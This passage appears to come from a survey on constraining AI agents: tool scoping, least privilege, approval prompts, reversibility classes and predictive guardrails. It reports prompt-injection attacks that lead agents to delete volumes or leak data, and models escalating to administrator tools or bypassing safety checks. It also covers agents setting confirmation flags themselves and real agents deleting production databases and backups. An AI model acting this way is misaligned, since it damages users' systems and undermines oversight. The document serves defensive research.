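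Iyer and Babu tested the method with a simulated agent that obeys planted text whenever the tool it calls for is visible. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools. With the same kind of path search but no authorization check, 25% of attacks succeeded, and with the check none did. Tests with seven language models produced the same 25% and 0%. The 25% follows from the test's design, because 20 of its 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The attack success rate returned to 25% when planted text could forge the authorizing fact. The benchmark also treats reading a file as authorization to delete it, which is weak approval.

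The method doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. After the user confirms the clean-up, the deletion tool is visible and the planted text may still be in the agent's context, so the agent could use the tool to delete *live*.

| System | What sets the scope, and when | Attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, revised during the run | 39.9% succeeded without it, 1.0% with it | About as many completed |
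| Conseca | A language model, before the run | Blocked one planted request where it was inappropriate | 12.0 of 20 completed, against 14.0 |
| Noyan's classifier | A trained classifier, before the run | Not tested | 23% lacked a needed permission |
| Iyer and Babu's gating | Tool descriptions written in advance, applied at each step | 25% succeeded without the authorization check, none with it | All completed at λ = 2 |

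Progent has the best evidence that it stops attacks, because its main tests used benchmarks that other researchers had built. Its argument rules also suit the clean-up best, since they are the only ones here that can distinguish *test-1* from *test-2* after the agent has read Priya's email. The company could combine them with Iyer and Babu's method, which would hide the deletion tool until the agent needs it. Progent's rules would then limit the tool to the listed volumes.

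### Do agents choose the weakest tool that works?

External limits would matter less if agents avoided unnecessary power on their own. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios covering eight kinds of work, from databases to healthcare. Each gave the agent three tools with modest permissions and three with stronger ones. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could do the job alone. The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have succeeded. The stronger tools worked immediately.

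Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one it hadn't tried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates were 65% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The results by type of risk imply rates of 43% for MiniMax-M2.7, 37% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 33% for Qwen3.5-397B and 32% for DeepSeek-v3.2. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet was at about 3%.

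Some agents chose the stronger tool at once, while others escalated after errors. Qwen3-4B, a small model from a later part of the study, began with an administrator's override when it had to raise a limit on a test service. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agent at PocketOS also turned to a more powerful credential after an error. The most common forms of over-privilege were using administrator rights and bypassing safety checks, while acting on more users or systems than necessary was usually the rarest.

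The instructions in the main test didn't mention privilege, and the agents had permission to use all six tools, so the results show what models do by default. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After this training, Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

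Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer weaker tools and to retry at the same level before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but less so as the weaker tools kept failing. Training worked better than instructions. The researchers first trained models on about 2,000 examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for finishing with the weaker tools and −1 for using a stronger one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 65% to 27%, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting reached 19%. Scores on general tests barely changed. The training scenarios had the same pattern of errors as the test, so the models may partly have learned that a second attempt always works.

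Even a rate of 3% is too high if the stronger tool can delete *live*. Training can reduce refused requests when the tool is unavailable, but it isn't a substitute for removing the tool.

### Letting the agent see what access costs

An agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, usually has no measure of how much privilege each option would use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose giving it one in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions and can temporarily add others from the *envelope*, a larger set chosen by its owner. Each added permission expires after a fixed time, and every minute the agent holds it uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. A *ceiling* forbids some permissions and combinations of permissions, however much of the budget is left.

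The cost per minute is

s × Σ h·w,

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The power w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has.

One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things. A session with one of these has an s of 1.5, and a session with two has an s of 3. The system doesn't allow a session to have all three. A session that has read private data stays labeled as having done so after the permission expires, because the data may still be in the agent's context.

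In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read comments from strangers, so borrowing read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access to a public repository introduces a second dangerous property, so both permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six more at a slightly higher price of 14 units a minute. It spends 93 units in total, compared with the 240 it would have spent by borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

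In a second example, planted text tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything. The user then receives one request for access to 22 more repositories, which looks odd from an agent that is supposed to be summarizing comments. Starting sub-agents wouldn't help the agent get further, because they share its budget and history.

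Both examples are calculations with invented settings, and nobody has tested whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save its budget and leave the task unfinished. The ceiling and the budget hold either way, as long as every credential goes through the system. But the budget limits how long the agent has access, and the tidying agent can delete *live* in a second. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want to forbid permissions that allow irreversible damage, or require approval for each use.

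### How much do approval prompts catch?

Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that casts doubt on such approval. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post about Claude Code, users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. At that time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic writes that people stop paying close attention after many prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. The acceptance rate doesn't prove this, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands.

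Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and reports a controlled experiment. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project with the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

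If the tidying agent has a 1% chance each day of trying to delete *live*, the volume has a 13% chance of surviving the year with no check on the agent's actions. An approver who catches 13.6% of the attempts raises that chance to 18%, and a classifier that catches 89% raises it to 80%.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people guarding their own production systems may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the product that contains the classifier. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes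 to production themselves.

Too many permission prompts can also lead users to widen an agent's permissions. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests. This comparison is rough, because users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but it supports asking them to approve a scope for the whole task. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates would have needed a decision from the user. Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining requests and describing them with facts from the permission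 system rather than the agent's own explanation, which planted text may have shaped.

### What scoping still has to predict

If the tidying agent can delete only *test-1* and *test-3*, nobody has to predict what would happen if it deleted *live*, or whether planted text could persuade it to try. This restriction works even if the agent has no foresight. But someone still has to predict which permissions the task will require, because the agent may fail with too few and do damage with too many.

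Scoping tools narrowly is hardest when the system must set all the permissions in advance. If it misses each needed permission with an independent probability of 2%, a task that needs 12 permissions has a 22% chance of lacking at least one. Progent updates the policy during the run, so it doesn't have to predict the whole task at the start. However, the updates then depend on emails and files that an attacker may have written. Conseca avoids that danger by ignoring their contents, so it can't base permissions on Priya's list of volumes.

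Testing can replace some of this foresight. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. One real skill that graphs a user's working hours also sent the report and the user's command history to an outside recipient. SkillScope generates tasks for a skill and repeats each one with a suspicious action removed. The action counts as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it or the task still succeeds without it. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 contained such actions. In a further test, restricting over-privileged actions reduced the number that ran by 89%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. Another request may need the same action, so SkillScope allows or blocks it depending on the task instead of deleting it.

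Withholding a permission the agent needs usually does less harm than granting one it doesn't, because the agent gets an error message and someone can correct the policy. The exception is work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as a data migration, where a missing permission can stop the agent halfway. Before the first irreversible step of such work, the company should confirm that the agent has every permission it needs.

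Scoping also doesn't establish what the permitted actions will do. If Priya's email had listed *test-2* by mistake, an approver who saw that the new permission matched the email would probably have accepted it. The agent would then have deleted the release program's settings without breaking any rule. A company that knew about the release program could prevent this with a permanent rule against deleting *test-2*. Progent's language model could not override that rule for any later task.

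## Which tool calls can be undone, and who decides?

A company that doesn't know about the release program can't write a rule to protect *test-2*, but it can keep a copy of every volume the agent deletes. If an action can be undone, nobody has to foresee its harm, as long as someone notices the harm while undoing is still possible.

### Noticing instead of predicting

Suppose the company keeps a copy of each deleted volume for seven days. Undoing a deletion works if

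d + n + r ≤ 7,

where d is the number of days before the harm appears, n is the number of days people take to notice it and find the cause, and r is the number of days they need to restore the volume. If the agent deletes *test-2* on Monday, production fails on Friday, so d is 4 and people have three days to find the cause and restore the settings. But production stays down until they do, so the copy limits the harm without preventing it.

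The billing program may not read *test-3* until 20 working days (28 calendar days) after the deletion, when the copy has been gone for three weeks. Railway's guide to database backups lists schedules that keep daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. The latest weekly backup could be a week old when the agent deletes *test-3*, and it would then expire about 23 days later, before the billing program needs it. A monthly backup would last long enough if it survived the deletion of the volume, but its contents could be a month out of date.

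With a seven-day copy, the state can't be recovered once the copy expires, and H* counts from then. Letting the copy expire is therefore the step that needs foresight. Whoever decides to do so has a week of evidence about what broke, which the agent didn't have on Monday. They still have to predict harms that take longer than a week to appear, or keep the copy until the monthly jobs have run.

### Five classes and three conditions

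*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five *reversibility classes*. The last column gives examples for the tidying agent.

| Class | What undoing takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | Read a file |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
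| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Rent a disk that it can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Delete a volume that only the hosting company can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Never act without explicit authorization | Email the customer list to a stranger |

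A call's least reversible effect determines its class, and any call that the software doesn't recognize goes in R4. Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, records the prior state in full.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

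The seven-day copy meets the condition about records, but the agent may lack the authority to use it. In the support thread *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway explains that when someone deletes a volume, it emails the account holder a link to restore it. The account holder can easily undo the deletion, but an agent that holds only a token can't, so for the agent the deletion is in R3.

A coding agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database and its snapshots. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes buying a more expensive support plan and waiting about 24 hours for Amazon to help restore the data.

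Whether a tool call can be undone can also depend on the software around the tool. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an ordinary text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost the text in a rich-text editor.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4 and 15% in R1.

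MCP lets developers annotate a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their classes, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. Some differences were unavoidable because the annotations can't express compensation, so they never translate to R2. But ten tools that the researchers had labeled R4 had annotations that translated to R0. The researchers' labels are drafts written with AI assistance, so a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the annotation is wrong.

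Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. This produced 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the original labels and 67 were higher. Of the 31 tools originally labeled R1, one kept that rating and 30 received higher ones. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. An R1 rating would let an agent act freely and correct its mistakes later, so a company should test whether each R1 tool's actions can be undone as claimed before granting that freedom.

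Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as a safeguard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their *session guard* adds the rule that once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have paused all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule requiring approval before every write would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule 1,895.

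All 11 extra catches come from treating a web request as a way for data to leave. If web requests count as ordinary reads, the guard also catches 18 attacks, with 1,891 approval requests, so the reversibility classes by themselves did about as well as asking before every write. Saving the prior state removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. The researchers replayed old runs without letting the agent respond to a pause, so the results don't show how much harm the guard would prevent.

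### Searching for a way back

Labels written in advance can miss whether an undo is available at the moment the agent acts. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that searches for calls that would reverse the proposed one. A person first writes down how the tools in a domain relate to each other, for instance that reconnecting a volume reverses disconnecting it. Each relation gives a score between 0 and 1:

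- An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in the relation.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition currently holds, and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation with a fractional loss ℓ scores w(1 − ℓ).
- An action that uses something up for good, or affects the outside world, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails. If the tidying agent proposes to disconnect a volume and email a stranger, the whole sequence scores 0 because the email does.

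Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six did worse on the retail tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but which a customer may have asked for.

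The search may have contributed nothing to the airline gains. In one test, the researchers limited POLAR to exact reversals. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also doesn't carry out the reversal or simulate the complete state after the action, so a high score doesn't prove the undo would work. And task reward doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

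### Do agents know what their tools do?

An agent that understood the effects of its tools might need fewer outside checks. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested this on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models operate simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. They ran each of its 128 functions, compared the service's state before and after, and found that 49 changed it. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 were destructive. All four agreed on 38 but split over cases such as overwriting a file or removing an empty directory.

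The benchmark's official score does not count unnecessary calls against a model. Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed 77% of the basic conversations, but only 62.5% when those with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated write counted as failures. Under the same stricter rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell only from 71.5% to 69%.

Kovalenko and Redchych then used MCP annotations to add information about effects to the function descriptions. Across eight models, this made no measurable difference to task success. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The researchers didn't tell the models to use the annotations or test whether that instruction would help.

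The models also rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than 6 with permission for every such action, even when a simulated user answered questions. But the user had already requested those actions, so asking for permission would often have been redundant.

Training can teach a model to ask for confirmation before destructive calls, at least with familiar tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After fine-tuning it made none, but the habit carried over only partly to online shop tools it had never seen.

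Even reading can remove an agent's options. Some message queues, for example, delete a message once a program has read it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) studies such reads with puzzles about time travel. The agent can read records, then go back and usually make one change, but it can't change anything it has read about. In one puzzle, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was on a van, and there is a 70% chance that someone left it behind. An agent that hasn't checked can go back and load the head itself. If it first looks at a photo that shows the head still in storage, it can no longer load it. Looking at the photo reduces the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%.

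In 30 puzzles with a record that was harmful to read, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. After a harmful read, they usually gave up the blocked change or predicted that it would fail. They seem to have understood the rule but not applied it before reading the record.

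A one-sentence reminder in the rules reduced these three models' harmful reads by a third to a half. Repeating it under every record reduced the rates to between 1% and 6%, although the reminder didn't identify which record was harmful. Kovalenko and Redchych found no such benefit from annotating each function, even for Haiku, which both studies tested. The results may differ because a harmful read in Zhang's puzzles makes the agent fail its own task, whereas an unnecessary deletion may have no consequences for the agent.

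### Who approves the call?

MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't define which program must ask for approval. It could be the server that provides the tool or the *host*, the application the user works in. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined the source code of both servers and hosts. It estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers also paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 finished applications among those 41, and 61% of the pairs didn't require a person's approval.

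Some servers require a *confirm=true* flag before a deletion, but the model can set this flag itself. In tests with planted instructions, models that attempted an unwanted deletion set the flag and succeeded in 127 of 169 cases, although the planted text hadn't mentioned the flag.

Hosts could instead ask for approval before calling any tool that lacks a read-only or non-destructive annotation. Yao and colleagues estimate that this would cut the unapproved share from 61% to about 5%. But for tools that had looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 33% to 83%. The extra prompts could add to approval fatigue.

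Better annotations would mean fewer prompts. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools. But even full annotations would not show an approver how to reverse an action or check whether it happened, because no MCP annotation can specify either (Trofimov and Novikov, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026).

### When undoing causes new harm

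Restoring a snapshot also reverses whatever other people have done since. Suppose the tidying agent changes a settings file on Monday and a colleague corrects a different setting on Wednesday. If the agent restores Monday's snapshot on Friday, the colleague's correction disappears. A longer undo window gives people more time to notice a mistake, but an undo late in that window can erase more work.

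Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone edited a file after the agent. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which removes only the agent's edit, preserved the later work in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. With the version-control system Git, a routine undo removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's mistaken one in place.

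An agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. A server can carry out a payment and then lose its connection before confirming it. If the agent pays again, the customer may pay twice, and if it issues a refund, it may refund a payment that never happened. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small Llama models on simulated lost confirmations. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Among the tasks they could complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Attaching an identifier to the request prevented every duplicate on the three services that could use it to recognize a repeat.

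Disclosure is harder to repair, because restoring a file doesn't make anyone forget its contents. People may also have acted on what they learned. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before an agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse what the supplier has already done. In such cases, the company has to control who can see the offer before it is final.

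Backups don't protect against an agent that can delete them too, as one could at PocketOS. AWS's *Deleting backups* describes a single command that permanently removes a backup from one of Amazon's storage services.

Suppose the tidying agent again has a 1% chance of deleting *live* on each of 200 working days. If the same mistake also deletes the backups, the chance of a permanent loss during the year is 87%. If the agent can't reach the backups and 99% of restorations succeed, that chance falls to about 2%, although the company would still have two outages on average. The company could let the agent create backups but allow only a separate account, with credentials the agent can't read, to delete them.

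## Do predictions of consequences make LLM agents safer?

A backup that the agent can't delete protects *live*, but no backup can unsend an email. If the agent needs permission for an action that nobody can undo, someone or something has to predict the result before the action runs. A *predictive guardrail* predicts the result of each action an LLM agent proposes, then warns the agent or blocks the action. Some guardrails base their predictions on statistics from earlier runs, and others use a language model.

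### Forecasts from recorded runs

*ProbGuard*, formerly Pro2Guard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), takes the statistical approach. An engineer first describes the situation with a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot that cooks, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the engineer marks the dangerous ones. ProbGuard then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, so ProbGuard estimates the probability of that move at 17%.

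These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Let P be the table of one-step probabilities, and let v be a violation state that the agent can't leave. The chance of a violation within h steps of state i is the entry in row i and column v of Pʰ. ProbGuard can use a fixed h, but by default it estimates the chance that the agent will never commit a violation. It intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold θ.

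Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When ProbGuard stopped every run whose chance of staying safe fell below 90%, only 2.6% were unsafe, but only 10.4% completed the task. This cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed runs by 82%, which is not much more selective than stopping runs at random. Warning the agent at the same threshold worked better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed runs by only 20%, because the agent could respond, for example by turning off the stove.

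In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. With θ at 0.3, it warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. With θ at 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the earlier warnings were no use for telling safe scenarios from unsafe ones. The estimates rest on only 30 runs per scenario. According to the paper's analysis, being 95% confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points takes 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for the household tasks.

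*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that do office and technical work. It studies leaks that build up from harmless-looking steps, as when an agent reads customer records, saves some notes and emails its team a summary that still contains the raw data. The model tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into five risk levels, from safe to violated. A violation occurs only if the agent has had access to sensitive data or credentials, used the network, and taken an irreversible action.

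Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which produced 357 runs. From 285 of them, they estimated these probabilities for the next step:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

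An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of committing a violation in the next step. The chance rises to about 24% within two steps (0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07) and 46% within five. The five-step risk from the critical level is lower, at 30%, only because the table mixes different kinds of task. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85% from the mild level and 97% from the elevated level. It is 56% to 67% in data handling, and below 5% from every level in system administration and debugging.

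Dhodapkar and Pishori also find that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model, in which an agent's risk level never falls and the agent can never finish its task, so even a small risk at each step adds up to certainty. At the critical level, the chance of avoiding a violation for 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or 0.07%. But the recorded runs lasted about eight steps on average. If an agent at the critical level also had a 14% chance of finishing at each step, it would commit a violation only a third of the time.

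### How much the type of task explains

On 72 test runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. Claude Haiku, which judged each step separately, detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing Haiku the three most recent actions increased both its detection rate and its false alarm rate.

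The monitor also had access to each run's task type, which explains nearly all of its success, so the result is weaker evidence for looking ahead than it appears. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run and nothing else would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The rule needs no Markov chain and could flag a run before its first step.

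The 100% violation rate in communication tasks is probably too high. The labels depend mostly on which tools the agent used, so an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email is counted as leaking it, even if the email contains nothing sensitive.

The low risk in technical tasks may be misleading too. The agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were doing technical work. Dhodapkar and Pishori's definition does not count it as a violation when an agent deletes a production volume with a local command without having read anything sensitive, however much the company loses. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, because the agent had read a credential and then sent an irreversible request over the network. But the forecast for a system administration task would have stayed below 5% until the agent sent that request, so it would have given no early warning.

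A risk below 5% per run can also be far too high, since an agent with even a 1% chance of deleting *live* each day will very likely delete it within a year.

Statistics from earlier runs also leave out any harm that appears after the recording stops. If the agent deletes *test-2* on Monday and the run ends that afternoon, the run is recorded as a successful clean-up. If the deletion causes a failure on Friday, someone would have to trace it to Monday's run and relabel that run before the Markov chain could learn from it.

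### Asking a language model what will happen

A language model can predict harms that nobody has recorded, because it was trained on text about similar systems. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. This solves the immediate problem, but it can break the package manager and other services that depend on the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only whether the action looks safe now would probably allow it.

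SafePred uses a language model to make two forecasts for each proposed action. The short-term forecast describes the next screen, and the long-term one describes the effect on the whole task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent can't remove. The model then lists the safety rules that the predicted results would break, and a program turns the list into a risk score. If every proposed action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the risks, revises its plan and tries again.

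The long-term forecast doesn't simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues argue that such simulations drift from reality, and that an attacker or a change in the environment can create a new risk at any stage. Their method avoids the drift, but it has no definite horizon, so nobody can check whether it covers the four days between deleting *test-2* and the failure of production. The danger of changing Python is also common knowledge among programmers, whereas the language model can account for a company's release program reading *test-2* only if its input mentions this.

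Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that don't predict consequences. They measured the performance gain on WASP, a benchmark of instructions planted on websites, and they classify all of its attacks as short-term risks. The gain is therefore little evidence of whether the long-term forecasts work.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) uses prediction to reduce an agent's reach. Its guardrail runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools. When the agent proposes a call, a language model predicts the next state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is still harmless, but at least one available action could lead to catastrophe. Unsafe states include those where every available action leads to failure, like the irrecoverable states that define H*. The guardrail blocks calls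 predicted to lead to unsafe states. For other calls, it predicts which tools would be dangerous in the next state and hides them before the agent chooses again.

In one example, an agent with an administrator's account would switch off the firewall to keep its access to a system. If SafeMCP hides the tool for doing that, the agent opens only the ports it needs. Suppose the tidying agent has just read a file containing a token for the whole account. SafeMCP could predict that the agent can now delete *live*, and hide the deletion tool. But SafeMCP hides whole tools, so the agent could no longer delete *test-1* either.

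Wang, Ren and colleagues report that SafeMCP reduced risk and kept agents useful on three benchmarks. The tools in its training data came from two of these benchmarks, ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it works with tools outside that data.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks the user's instruction to a phone agent and then each of the agent's actions, because one wrong tap can buy or delete something. To check an action, a model describes in words the screen that would follow and labels the action safe or unsafe. The paper reports results on 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones as scores that combine two error rates with different weights. The rates given here are calculated from those scores. With the checks, an agent based on GPT-5.1 completed 13% of the risky tasks, down from 37%, but refused 22% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. For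 Gemini 3.1 Pro, completion of risky tasks fell from 46% to 16%, and refusal of harmless tasks rose from zero to 26%.

Yu and colleagues also found that predicting the next screen is a different skill from recognizing danger. Their model answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83% for people. MobileWorld, a model trained only to predict screens, scored 71%, and the general model it was based on scored 70%. But MobileWorld detected 51% of unsafe runs, compared with 64% for the general model.

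These guardrails call a language model at least once per action, which takes a lot of compute. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of the risk.

### Optional and binding forecasts

SafePred, SafeMCP and SeerGuard all combine a forecast with other safeguards, such as a list of rules or a second chance for the agent, so an overall improvement doesn't show whether the forecast caused it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts separately.

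The study tested agents with three levels of access to forecasts. At the first level, the agent had none. At the second, it could consult a predictor about an action and could ignore the answer. At the third, a guardrail checked every eligible action, blocked those with too high a predicted risk, and gave the agent the reason. The agent could then propose another action, which the guardrail also checked. The predictor worked much as in SafePred, describing the next result and possible later risks without simulating the steps between them. By default, the same language model chose the actions and made the forecasts.

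The office tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark with rules about which tools, files and information each agent may use. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with the number and seriousness of rule breaches. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Acting model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
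|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised the safety scores of all four models in these tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The effect on task completion varied. Qwen gained 8.3 points in safety and lost about one point in completion, while GLM gained 10.1 and lost 8.4. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen three times without forecasts, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than the variation between identical tests.

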